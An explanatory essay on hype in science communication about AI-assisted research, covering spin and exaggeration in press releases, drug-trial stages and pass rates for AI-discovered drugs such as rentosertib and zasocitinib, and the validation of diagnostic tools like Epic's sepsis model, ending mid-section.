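# Hype in press releases about early-stage AI-assisted research, and its effect on public expectations

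## What hype is and how a research result reaches the public

Hype, in science, means public claims about a result or technology that go beyond the evidence, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”* (Intemann, 2022) cites studies that found it in stem cell research, brain imaging, nanotechnology, genetics, nutrition and artificial intelligence (AI). It appears in grant applications, journal articles, press releases and news stories. Early-stage results, which have not yet passed the tests their field requires before people can rely on them, are prone to hype because most of the excitement is about what they might lead to.

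Face recognition, in which a machine-learning model matches photographs of people, offers an example. In 2014 Taigman and colleagues wrote of models "closely approaching human-level performance", and in 2018 Cheng, Zhu and Gong wrote of a "convenient and non-intrusive means" of identification with many uses. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025), a paper about the social benefits that machine-learning researchers claim for their work, quotes both lines as hype. It sets them beside the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition error. The arrest points to what a good score on a collection of photographs leaves untested: whether a model still works on the poor pictures police often have, how often it picks out the wrong person from a very large collection, and what officers do with a wrong match. The arrest does not show that either group's model was faulty.

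### Hype, exaggeration and spin

A press release is a text that an institution, journal or company sends to reporters to announce a result. Researchers who study press releases call a statement exaggerated if it is stronger than the matching statement in the journal article. By this definition, a press release that accurately repeats an overstated article is not exaggerated.

The research article itself can contain spin, which means presenting a study's results so that they look more favourable than the data warrant. Spin often appears in the abstract, the summary at the head of a paper. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on the practice. Several of those reports built on a definition by Boutron and colleagues, which covers strategies for making a treatment look beneficial, "whatever their motive", when the trial's main outcome showed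 no statistically significant difference (none large enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence). Some researchers treat the lack of such a difference as proof that two treatments work equally well. Others write that a treatment "increases" something when they ran no randomised trial. Others leave disappointing outcomes out of the abstract. In one set of 43 wound-care trials, 32 papers gave at least one non-significant result in the main text, but only 12 did so in the abstract.

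In a hypothetical case, an AI model picks out a molecule, and a laboratory gives it to mice with tumours to see whether they live longer. The mice do not live longer, but their tumours grow more slowly. The journal article reports both results.

| Kind of statement | Wording | What the writer has done |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate enthusiasm | "We're thrilled that it slowed tumours in mice, and puzzled that they lived no longer." | Shown strong feeling and kept the facts whole |
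| Spin, in the abstract | "The molecule markedly slowed tumour growth in mice." | Told the truth, minus the outcome the study was for |
| Exaggeration, in the press release | "The molecule slows the growth of tumours." | Dropped the mice |
| Hype, in any public text | "AI has found a new treatment for cancer." | Promised patients something no one has tested in patients |
| Fraud | "The treated mice lived twice as long." | Made it up |

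The categories overlap, since spin and exaggeration become hype once they shape what the public hears. Hype is more clearly distinct from fraud. Some writers have used the word hype for Theranos, which said it could run many diagnostic tests on a single drop of blood, but Intemann objects that the company fabricated claims about what its technology could do. Fraud of that kind corrupts the findings, while a study can be hyped even when its findings are sound.

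It is hard to tell when enthusiasm is hype. *Hype, Incentives, and Culture* (2025), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, places most hype in a grey zone of mood and metaphor. A scientist who calls a result amazing may well be amazed, and nobody can check. Ordinary American praise also sounds like hype to much of the world, and a warm endorsement in one industry may sound dismissive in another.

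### When exaggeration becomes hype

Scholars disagree about how much of this counts as hype. The legal scholar Caulfield, writing on genetics, defines hype as the "inappropriate exaggeration" of the state or potential benefits of an area of science. Intemann's paper is largely about what "inappropriate" means in that definition. On this view, exaggeration alone isn't enough to make a claim hype, because scientific reasoning always goes beyond the available data. Patients, investors and officials want to know what will happen next, and any answer must extend past what a study measured.

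According to Intemann, science communication aims to be accurate and clear, to help people make predictions, and to build enthusiasm and trust. Hype overstates benefits, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides risks or invites conclusions the evidence does not support. It promotes enthusiasm but undermines the other goals. A statement can be hype even if it is true and the speaker does not intend to deceive anyone.

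Intemann's main case is a *Washington Post* story from June 2016, whose headline said that a stem cell experiment had "stunned" Stanford researchers and "helped stroke patient walk". The experiment was a phase I trial, the first stage of testing in people, which looks mainly at safety. It had eighteen patients and no comparison group, so it could not show that the cells had helped anyone walk. Six patients had serious adverse effects. The lead researcher warned against overselling, and in the same interview described a 71-year-old wheelchair user who was walking again. The article included the caveats about the trial's design, such as its small size and limited purpose, but the headline and the anecdote suggested that the treatment worked.

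Leaving out evidence can also create hype. News stories about athletes who had platelet-rich plasma injections for their injuries failed to mention that trials had found no benefit for a variety of sports injuries, though the stories mostly did not claim that science supported the treatment.

Intemann's account implies two value judgements, one about the audience and the other about how much evidence is enough. Newspaper readers cannot discount a bold forecast the way experts reading a grant proposal can. How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several heads of government praised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on the basis of two non-randomised studies with fewer than forty patients each. Lupus patients who depended on the drug then faced shortages, and some COVID-19 patients refused to join trials of other treatments.

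Not everyone accepts this framing. The sociologist Peter Weingart also counts overblown warnings as hype, such as the 1995 news reports that frightened some patients into stopping their blood-pressure drugs. Intemann prefers to call that alarmism, because the speaker wants to encourage caution, not excitement. Auch, in *Hype, Argumentation, and Scientific Dissemination*, agrees that the label "hype" carries a value judgement, but says the damage is to people's sense of whom to believe. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* takes nearly the opposite view of the word's meaning, defining AI hype as "a lie of exaggeration" about what a tool can do, and so as a fundamentally technical claim. The paper argues that the label distracts from social and economic questions. Roberson, in *Can hype be a force for good?*, asks whether sensational science might get people thinking about possible futures.

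Intemann better explains why the same sentence can be harmless in a proposal and harmful in a headline. But on Intemann's account, two careful people who weigh errors differently will disagree about whether a sentence is hype, which makes hype hard to count. A simpler test, whether the claim goes beyond the evidence, is easier to apply to thousands of documents, though it will also count as hype some statements that mislead nobody.

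### Who handles a claim, and what each of them gains

Researchers usually first report a result in a manuscript. They may post it online immediately as a preprint, a version that no journal has yet vetted. When they submit it to a journal or conference, it goes through peer review, in which other specialists read and criticise it before the editors decide whether to publish. Reviewers judge the argument and the reported data but seldom repeat the work, and they do not normally see the press release.

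Researchers gain grants and prestige from stronger claims, and some admit it. Soto-Sanfiel, in *Scientist views on Science Communication hype*, ran online focus groups with 24 quantum physicists. According to *Hype in science communication*, the physicists acknowledged that they help create hype and use it to secure funding. They were uneasy about its effect on integrity, but tended to blame the academic system and play down their own part. So small a group from one field cannot show how common the practice is, but the admission is notable because it came from scientists, and complaints about hype often start with reporters.

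The press officer, who usually works in a university's marketing or public relations department, handles the result next. In *The coverage of basic and applied research in press releases on EurekAlert!*, Zhang, Joubert and colleagues describe how the officer has to balance respecting scientific norms of accuracy with giving journalists something they will want to run. The main aim of a press release is to get coverage, so a stronger claim helps the officer do the job. Journals and their publishers also want coverage, and many send out their own releases.

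Most large institutions pay a service to distribute their press releases rather than relying on a private list of reporters. The best known is EurekAlert!, a nonprofit platform that the American Association for the Advancement of Science launched in 1996. Only press staff at eligible research organisations may post there. By early 2021 it held 455,703 releases. The public can read them for free, and journalists can apply for access to releases still under embargo. An embargo lets reporters see a result early if they agree to publish nothing before a set time. This gives them time to call outside experts, and it also means that many outlets run the same story at the same hour. EurekAlert! is funded partly by fees, so it benefits from a steady flow of releases, though not obviously from stronger claims in any one of them.

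Zhang and colleagues analysed 116,777 press releases from 2015 to 2022, and more than half concerned basic research, meaning work without a practical use in view. Press officers also seem to have reworded basic research more heavily than applied research. Their job is to rewrite for clarity, but when a paper describes no application, a press officer looking for a news angle has a reason to add one.

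Reporters work fast and need stories that editors will take and people will read. Zhang and colleagues note from earlier studies that news stories often closely resemble the press release, so a claim made in the release has a good chance of reaching the public. Science Media Centre Spain, in *How to spot hype in a scientific field*, treats spotting hype as part of a science journalist's daily work.

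Readers play a part in hype. As a guest put it in Tech Policy Press' *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, "you cannot hype alone". A strong claim offers readers hope or a good story, and Intemann points out that exaggeration works best on what people already want to believe. Cognitive Wonderland's *Science Communication and the Hype Machine* argues that the public's general confidence in scientists, though good in itself, becomes a problem when scientists have reasons to oversell.

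Companies can skip many of the usual steps between a result and the public by announcing it on their own blogs before submitting it to a journal. A stronger claim may bring them customers and investors as well as attention.

### What "AI-assisted" can mean

AI-assisted research is research in which a machine-learning system did a substantial part of the work, though in practice people use the phrase far more loosely. The work of Kristin Branson's laboratory at the Janelia Research Campus in the United States is at the modest end of the range. In Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), Branson, a computer scientist, describes bringing computer vision to neuroscience, where much of the effort goes into problems such as designing a good training dataset and telling whether a method works. In such a project, a model may do one job, such as measuring what appears in a set of images,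 while people choose the question and interpret the answer. In other projects a model does more, ranking thousands of molecules so that chemists can make and test a handful. At the far end, a system writes a whole proof or runs most of a project, and people check the output.

A headline can say "AI discovers" whether software did a small part of the research or nearly all of it. A reader who assumes the software did nearly everything will credit it with the chemists' work. The phrase also doesn't show how far the result has progressed, since a molecule hasn't passed any more tests just because a model chose it instead of a chemist.

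Much of the field's vocabulary is ambiguous in the same way. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, use "glosslighting" to mean taking a familiar term, giving it a narrow technical meaning, and benefiting from the familiar one. One of their examples is "reasoning". Wei and colleagues introduced a method of getting language models (AI systems that produce text) to write out intermediate steps. They left open whether the models actually reason, but the title of their paper says that the method "elicits reasoning". A researcher who faces an objection can always fall back on the technical sense. For LaCroix and colleagues, glosslighting need not be intentional; it is enough that the effect is foreseeable and that institutions reward it.

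Some of these words, however, are old and were not meant as hype. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, points out that "learn" goes back to Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on programs that played checkers. Wilson advises researchers to tell reporters what such a word means in context, or to use a plainer one, without scolding people for using metaphors.

### What machine-learning researchers say about it

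*The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of how AI researchers communicate their work. It draws on nearly 100 hours of recorded interviews with 108 researchers, most of whom held doctorates. John Gallagher is a professor of English at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab, which IBM sponsors, funded the project.

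The interviewees often corrected other people's ideas about AI. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Research project outcomes*, news coverage fed both inflated hopes and unrealistic fears, and films such as *The Terminator* had shaped public expectations. Technical terms caused trouble even among academics, because colleagues in other disciplines used them differently.

That places much of the hype outside the laboratory, where one would expect researchers to place it. The quantum physicists more openly acknowledged their own part in it, and the publisher's description of Gallagher's later book, *AI Through the Experts' Eyes*, refers to hype from both inside and outside the field. Interviews can show how researchers understand the problem, but not how often those researchers overstate their results.

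The interviewees said that publishing practices in their own field make some claims unreliable before a press officer works on them. A few large conferences dominate machine learning, researchers move from one submission deadline to the next, and preprint servers such as arXiv speed everything up. The resulting papers are less polished and contain more errors.

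## The stages between an AI-found molecule and an approved drug

A molecule that looks promising on a computer is still far from being an approved drug. According to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods for designing molecules, it usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from choosing a biological target to approval, including a median of 8.3 years for trials in people. A company or university can issue a press release at any point in this process, so how much readers should expect from it depends mostly on which tests the molecule has already passed.

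The table's figures for the three trial phases come from *Step 3*, a guide to human trials from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies may sell in the United States. The headlines are for an imaginary pill to treat lung scarring.

| Stage | What researchers test | Usual length | Share that goes on | A headline the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer prediction | Whether the molecule ought to fit a protein involved in the disease | Days to months | Very few | "Computer picks out molecule to test against lung scarring" |
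| Laboratory dish | Whether the real molecule acts on the protein and on cells | Months to years | Few | "Molecule blocks scarring in lung cells" |
| Animals | Whether it helps, at what dose, and how toxic it is | Months to years | Roughly 2 to 10% of everything that enters laboratory and animal testing | "Molecule reduces lung scarring in mice" |
| Phase I | Safety and dose in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% | "Experimental lung drug safe enough to test further" |
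| Phase II | First signs of benefit, and side effects, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | "Lung drug shows early promise in small trial" |
| Phase III | Benefit and safety in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | About 25 to 30% | "Drug slows lung scarring in large trial" |
| Regulatory review | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks, on all the evidence | Roughly 6 to 10 months | Most | "FDA approves drug for lung scarring" |

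### From a computer's hit to the first volunteer

Researchers start by choosing a target, usually a protein that they believe drives the disease. A model then searches a library for molecules that should fit a pocket in that protein and block it, or generates new ones. A guest on Science Friday, an American radio programme, explained that AI can search many billions of molecules very quickly for these "hits", and warned against the illusion that the drug has then been found. A hit is only a prediction, because chemists may not have made the molecule yet, and when they do, it may not bind to the protein.

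In the laboratory, chemists make the molecule and biologists test it on purified protein, cells or bacteria. Drug Target Review (2026), a trade magazine, describes one success, in which an AI system called CAMPER designed a chain of twelve amino acids that kills *Staphylococcus* bacteria. That is much better evidence than a high score on stored data. But a substance can kill bacteria in a dish, as bleach does, and still be unusable as a drug, because a drug has to work inside the body at a dose the patient can tolerate.

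Animal studies are the first test of that. They are usually small, but as Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* explains, they must give detailed information on dosing and toxicity. Most candidates get no further. BrightFocus, an American research charity, gives a rule of thumb that for every 250 potential treatments in preclinical work (everything before trials in people), five are in trials and one is at FDA review. Biotech Unveiled's *What Are The Odds A Drug Will Make It?* puts the share that reaches trials at under 10%. Both figures are rough, because laboratories keep no common register of the molecules they abandon.

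Before giving the drug to anyone, the developer sends the FDA its animal data, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The FDA then has 30 days to let the trial begin or put it on hold. Companies often announce this step as FDA "clearance", which readers can easily mistake for approval. Clearance means only that the FDA considers the risk to volunteers acceptable.

### Trials in people

Phase I researchers usually recruit healthy volunteers, though for cancer drugs they recruit patients. They test what dose people can tolerate and look for side effects that appear quickly. A pass means that people tolerated the drug well enough for the developer to continue to further trials. It is little evidence that the drug treats the disease, and it is no evidence of this when the volunteers are healthy, because they do not have the disease.

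Phase II is the first serious test in people who have the disease. The FDA cautions that even a few hundred patients are too few to show whether a drug will be beneficial, so a good result mainly justifies a bigger trial. About two thirds of the drugs that enter Phase II go no further. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, 50 to 60% of Phase II failures happen because the drug doesn't work, and another 30% because it isn't safe enough.

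In Phase III, researchers compare the drug with a placebo (a dummy treatment) or an existing drug. The larger number of patients helps reveal harms as well as benefits, since a side effect that affects one patient in 500 will probably not show up in a trial of 100. A developer normally needs good data from two large controlled trials before it can apply for approval. FDA reviewers then go through all the animal and human data, according to a Florida Department of Health factsheet. In Phase IV, after approval, researchers monitor several thousand more patients for problems.

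The later stages also cost the most. Santoro (2026), writing for the economics site ProMarket, puts the average cost at about $4 million for a Phase I study, $13 million for Phase II, and $20 million, often far more, for Phase III.

### What a better Phase I pass rate is worth

A drug has to pass every phase in turn, so its overall chance is the pass rates multiplied together. The FDA gives a range for Phase III, which leads to two answers:

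0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 = 0.058

0.70 × 0.33 × 0.30 = 0.069

So about six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase I get through Phase III.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) was the first study to count how many AI-discovered molecules succeed in trials. Among molecules from biotech companies built around AI, 80 to 90% passed Phase I. The next table uses that rate instead of the FDA's 70% and adds two hypothetical cases for comparison.

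| Assumption | Overall chance if 25% pass Phase III | Overall chance if 30% pass Phase III |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's figures | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Phase I rate of 80% | 6.6% | 7.9% |
| Phase I rate of 90% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Every drug passes Phase I | 8.3% | 9.9% |
| Phase I stays at 70%, Phase II rises to 50% | 8.8% | 10.5% |

The higher Phase I success rate adds one or two drugs per hundred. Most drugs already pass Phase I, so there is little left to gain there. Even if every drug passed Phase I, the gain would be smaller than if half the drugs in Phase II passed.

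This result depends on the FDA's base rates, and other estimates differ. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an industry group, counted trials from 2006 to 2015. Biotech Unveiled quotes pass rates from that count of about 63% for Phase I, 30% for Phase II and 58% for Phase III, which multiply to 11%. PharmTech's *Clinical Development Success Rates Examined in New BIO Report* (2016) gives the overall chance as about one in ten. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* gives 52% for Phase I, 28.9% for Phase II and 8.1% overall.

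A base rate of 52% leaves more room for improvement. Raising it to 80 or 90% increases the overall chance from 8.1% to between 12.5 and 14%. Santoro reports that Boston Consulting Group (BCG), the consultancy behind the 2024 count, estimated a bigger gain, from 5–10% to 9–18%. An enthusiast can therefore correctly calculate that AI has nearly doubled a drug's chances, and a sceptic that it has added a percentage point or two. By both calculations, more than four in five AI-discovered drugs would still fail.

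The 80 to 90% figure is uncertain. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* bases it on 24 molecules that had finished Phase I by December 2023, of which 21 succeeded. A 95% confidence interval for 21 out of 24 is roughly 69 to 96%, so the true rate could be about the same as the FDA's 70%. The molecules were also not a random sample. Before 2020, most AI molecules in trials were repurposed, meaning researchers had first developed them for something else. A drug that people have already taken safely is more likely to pass a safety trial, which may have raised the early success rate.

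Health Tech World (2024) headlined its story on the study "AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans". The story itself mentioned the small sample and reported a Phase II success rate of about 40%, which is close to the usual rate for Phase II, the first stage that tests whether a drug works. Adding "in Phase I" would have made the headline accurate.

Newer counts are larger but don't yet settle the matter. IntuitionLabs (2026), a company that sells AI services to the drug industry, cites an analysis presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. The analysis covered 117 AI-enabled treatments, from 63 companies, that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II. The ratio of eight to sixty (13%) is not a pass rate, because a drug can complete a phase and fail it, and many of the sixty may still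 be in Phase II or waiting to start it.

Reviewers of the field are mostly cautious. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, AI-discovered compounds have so far moved through trials at about the same rate as others, though too few have finished for a firm conclusion. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, find that about 90% of drug candidates that enter clinical trials still don't reach approval. *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs* reports little independent evidence that AI improves a cancer drug's odds of getting from a first trial to approval.

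### Why good molecules still fail

If AI does help in Phase I but not in Phase II, this is probably because the two phases test different things. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, for instance how long it stays in the blood and what it does to the liver. Phase II tests the idea that acting on a particular protein will help people with a particular disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that AI seems good at producing molecules that behave well in the body, but has not yet made the biological idea less risky.

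Andreas Bender, Jack Scannell, David Shaywitz and co-authors developed this argument in a 2026 Perspective article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, calling the evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz explains their reasoning in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026).

A ligand is a molecule that binds to a target. To be a drug, it also has to reach the right tissue in a sufficient amount, avoid affecting other proteins, be safe, and make patients better. Public databases list more than a million ligands with known biological activity, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. Drug companies were never short of ligands, though a model that finds them faster may still be a technical achievement.

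Laboratories cannot measure a patient's recovery, so they measure a quick proxy for it. A molecule's effect on one cell type at one concentration may reveal little about its effect on a patient. Sometimes a second laboratory runs what looks like the same experiment and gets a different result. More data does not fix this. If a test on cells predicts patients' outcomes no better than a coin toss, a model that predicts the test's results perfectly will predict patients' outcomes no better. Scannell similarly argues that AI fed data from poor biological models produces wrong answers faster.

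Bender and colleagues also modelled the effect of improving speed, cost or the chance of success by the same amount at different stages. Raising the chance of success around Phase II helped most. Yet much AI work goes into finding hits and ligands because researchers have plenty of labelled data there, a choice Shaywitz compares to looking for lost keys under a streetlight.

In the Perspective, Bender and colleagues also criticise how researchers judge their models. Two models can get nearly the same overall score even though one is better at finding the few compounds worth pursuing and the other is better at ruling out dangerous ones. Which is more useful depends on the project. Bender and colleagues would judge a model mainly by whether it improves decisions, such as which compound to advance or which weak programme to stop.

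Their caution has some historical support. In Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell recalls that DNA sequencing, protein structure analysis and computational drug design all became much more efficient while drug research produced less for the money spent. Some recent failures of AI-discovered drugs fit the same pattern. Santoro reports that Recursion, a prominent AI drug company, dropped its lead AI-discovered programme in 2025 after early signs of benefit did not last. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS failed to get beyond an early trial.

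Optimists expect better data and faster trials to change this. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), Robert Nelsen of the biotech investor Arch Venture Partners says the field needs more data for models of biology, and regulatory reform so that it can move faster. He expects AI to "fundamentally disrupt the industry" once it has the cellular and population data, and eventually quantum computing. Large drug companies are investing with similar expectations. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) describes Bristol Myers Squibb and Eli Lilly building their own AI computing centres, partly to run models on data that only they hold, but warns that the path from better models to better medicines "is not automatic".

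Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, makes a more specific optimistic case. In Shaywitz's account, she accepts most of the diagnosis. AI has become good at making molecules against a known mechanism, but that mechanism is often the wrong one, and companies crowd around the few they trust. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets. Koller proposes measuring much more human biology, especially how cells and tissues respond when researchers disturb them, and using AI to build models of particular diseases. Better measurements could show earlier whether a drug is reaching its target and which patients are likely to respond. That would let companies enrol the right people, run shorter trials and stop failing trials sooner.

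Shaywitz finds this appealing but slow. Before anyone can use an early signal in place of a later outcome, researchers have to follow enough patients to learn that one predicts the other. Shaywitz worked on such signals at Merck nearly two decades ago and remembers how much proof a company wanted before it would stop developing a drug because of one. Regulators want even more. Companies also have less incentive to do this work than to develop a molecule, which they can patent, because a better way of predicting patients' outcomes may help their competitors too. Bijan Salehizadeh of the investment firm NaviMed Capital fears that AI will mostly help with the easier paperwork, while the big costs lie in setting up large trials at hundreds of sites and recruiting for them.

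The critics make the stronger case about what AI has done for patients so far, but their evidence about its future effects is weaker. A drug that finishes Phase II in 2026 may have started as a computer prediction in 2019 or 2020, so today's pass rates partly reflect much older software. Newer models may choose better targets, but it will take years of drug trials to find out.

### Four announcements and what became of them

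In February 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced halicin under the headline "Artificial intelligence yields new antibiotic". They had trained a model on about 2,300 molecules tested against *E. coli* bacteria, then used it to search a library of about 6,000 compounds. Halicin, which other researchers had once studied for diabetes, killed several drug-resistant bacteria in dishes and treated infections in mice. The headline was true in the laboratory sense of "antibiotic", a substance that kills bacteria or stops them growing, but most readers understand the word to mean a medicine. Five years later no one had begun testing halicin in people.

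DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, got further. In January 2020 Exscientia, a British AI company, and Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma of Japan announced that it was entering Phase I, emphasising that the early research had taken less than a year instead of the typical four and a half. Sumitomo dropped the drug after Phase I, even though it had shown a favourable safety profile. Companies abandon drugs for many reasons, including competition and changes of strategy, so this does not prove that the AI designed a bad molecule. But the time saved in design was not evidence that the drug would help patients. Cases like this also make pass rates hard to calculate, because an analyst could record a drug that seemed safe but went no further as either a success or a failure.

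#### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a stronger case for AI. The disease scars the lungs and has a high death rate. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico used AI both to pick a protein called TNIK as the target and to generate a molecule that blocks it. Going from the target to a preclinical candidate took roughly 18 months. A Phase I trial in 78 healthy people then found the drug safe enough to continue.

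The next stage was a Phase IIa trial, a small, early kind of Phase II. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups of about 18. One group took a placebo, and the others took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Treatment lasted twelve weeks, and patients stayed on their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath.

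Patients on 60 mg a day gained a mean of 98.4 mL, while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL. Both averages are uncertain. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. Combining these results gives a difference of about 119 mL, with a rough 95% interval from −11 to 248 mL. The drug may therefore have a large effect, but the trial does not quite rule out no effect. The data on quality of life were "largely inconclusive", though patients on the top dose reported less trouble from coughing.

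Seven patients stopped taking the drug because of liver injury or dysfunction, and four of them were also on nintedanib, an existing drug for the disease. Only 12 of the 18 patients on the top dose completed the course, compared with 88% of those on placebo, the trade magazine Drug Discovery and Development reported. Peking Union Medical College Hospital, whose team led the trial, described the drug in *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* as well tolerated, with "no serious safety issues observed". In drug trials, a "serious" event is roughly one that kills someone, endangers life or requires a hospital stay, so the statement may be correct, but few patients who read it would guess that a third of the top-dose group did not complete the course.

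The result was also overstated later, in an article by specialists for other specialists. *ERS Congress 2025*, a journal's review of a respiratory medicine congress, gives a gain of 188 mL for "the treatment group". That figure comes from a subgroup, the patients who were not taking standard drugs for the disease, who gained 187.8 mL. It is almost twice the average for everyone on the top dose.

In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced "the World's First Phase III Trial of a Generative AI-Driven Innovative Drug". The word "generative" matters because another company, Generate Biomedicines, had already started Phase III in January with an asthma antibody that it describes as "optimized using AI", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

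The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reports that 320 patients in the trial, at 47 centres in China, will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors will know which. The main measure is how fast lung capacity falls over the year. AIAIAI.FYI gives October 2029 as the expected date for the main results.

There is good reason to wait for them. Ziritaxestat, another drug for the same disease, had also looked promising in a small twelve-week trial. Two Phase III trials followed, with about 1,300 patients in total, but the developers stopped both early. The drug had not slowed the loss of lung capacity.

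Rentosertib has continued to make news. In November, Griffin (2026), a doctor writing in *The Arising*, discussed evidence that it had shifted "aging clocks", another proxy measure, which estimate biological age. Griffin wrote that breathing and safety "remain the decisive tests".

#### Zasocitinib and the label "AI-discovered"

Zasocitinib is the furthest along of the four. It is a pill for plaque psoriasis, which causes scaly patches on the skin, and blocks a protein called TYK2. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese company Takeda bought it for $4 billion at the end of 2022, according to BioSpace's *Takeda's $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off*.

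In two Phase III trials, 69 to 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after sixteen weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* reports that one of the trials had 1,108 participants. The rate of serious side effects was 3% on zasocitinib and less than 1% on placebo, according to AJMC (2026). Takeda also compared the drug directly with Sotyktu, a pill already on sale that blocks the same protein. Skin cleared completely in 35% of patients on zasocitinib and 14% on Sotyktu.

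That is strong evidence that the drug works. The FDA has begun a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If the FDA approves zasocitinib, some people will call it the first approved AI-discovered drug. In mid-November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI listed no AI-discovered drugs with full FDA approval.

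AIAIAI.FYI reports that Peter Tummino, president of research and development at Nimbus, rejected the phrase "first AI-approved drug" as "not the term I would use" for the compound the company identified in 2020. His objection is unusual because Nimbus stands to gain from the praise. Its researchers used physics-based simulations together with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. The FDA cannot settle whether the phrase is accurate, because its approval records don't classify drugs by whether anyone used AI to discover them, as IntuitionLabs notes.

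There is no agreed threshold for how much researchers must use AI before a drug counts as AI-discovered. They can use it to find the target, design the molecule or predict how the molecule will behave, and success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others. Trials of Sotyktu had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis, so zasocitinib's success is evidence that computers can help chemists make a better molecule for a known target. Rentosertib is a harder test of AI because Insilico also used AI to choose the target.

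The label also affects the statistics. So few AI-assisted drugs have finished Phase III that counting zasocitinib as one noticeably raises their pass rate.

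## The stages for diagnostic tools, new materials and mathematical proofs

Drug trials take years because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients. Mathematicians, by contrast, can sometimes establish within a day that a new result is correct. Crystals that a computer predicts today may take decades to be used in a product, and most never will be.

The word "validated" means something different in each of these fields. In machine learning, a validation set is often the part of the data that developers use to tune a model. A hospital that asks whether a diagnostic tool has been validated usually wants to know how it performed on patients elsewhere. Materials scientists may consider a prediction validated once someone has made the compound, even if it has no practical use. For mathematicians, validation means establishing that a proof has no gaps.

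### From stored scans to patients

A diagnostic model reads a scan or a patient's record and estimates how likely a disease is. Its developers start with stored cases whose outcome they already know, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. This lets them detect a model that has only memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a misleading pattern found throughout the collection. For example, if a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model may learn to recognise images from that machine, and it will then do well on the test images too. Scores also come out too high when scans of the same patient end up in both the training and test sets.

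External validation tests a model on data from places or times not used to build it. It can reveal that the model relies on whether a scan came from a portable machine, or that it depends on one make of scanner, one age group or one hospital's habits of recording diagnoses. But stored records are more complete and accurate than the data available during a working day, because by the time researchers download them, late blood test results have arrived and someone has corrected the typing errors.

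In a prospective study, researchers fix their plan and then run the model on cases as they arise, often without showing staff its output. Missing and delayed data can now lower its measured performance. Such a silent test can't show whether patients would benefit, because that depends on what doctors do with the output. They may ignore a tool that raises too many alarms, or trust it when it is wrong. A randomised trial tests the tool and the staff together. After that, someone has to keep monitoring the tool, because hospitals replace scanners and the mix of patients changes.

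A tool can go on sale without completing this sequence. Khairil and colleagues report that the FDA had authorised more than 950 AI-enabled devices by 2025. Makers bring most such devices to the American market by showing that they are similar enough to one already on sale, which seldom requires a randomised trial. "FDA-authorised" is therefore much weaker evidence of benefit for a diagnostic tool than "FDA-approved" is for a drug.

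#### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, supplied a model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scored each patient every 15 minutes, and hospitals could set it to alert staff when a score was high. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before outside researchers published a large test of it.

Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. This figure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays and got 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an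 alert in 18% of all stays.

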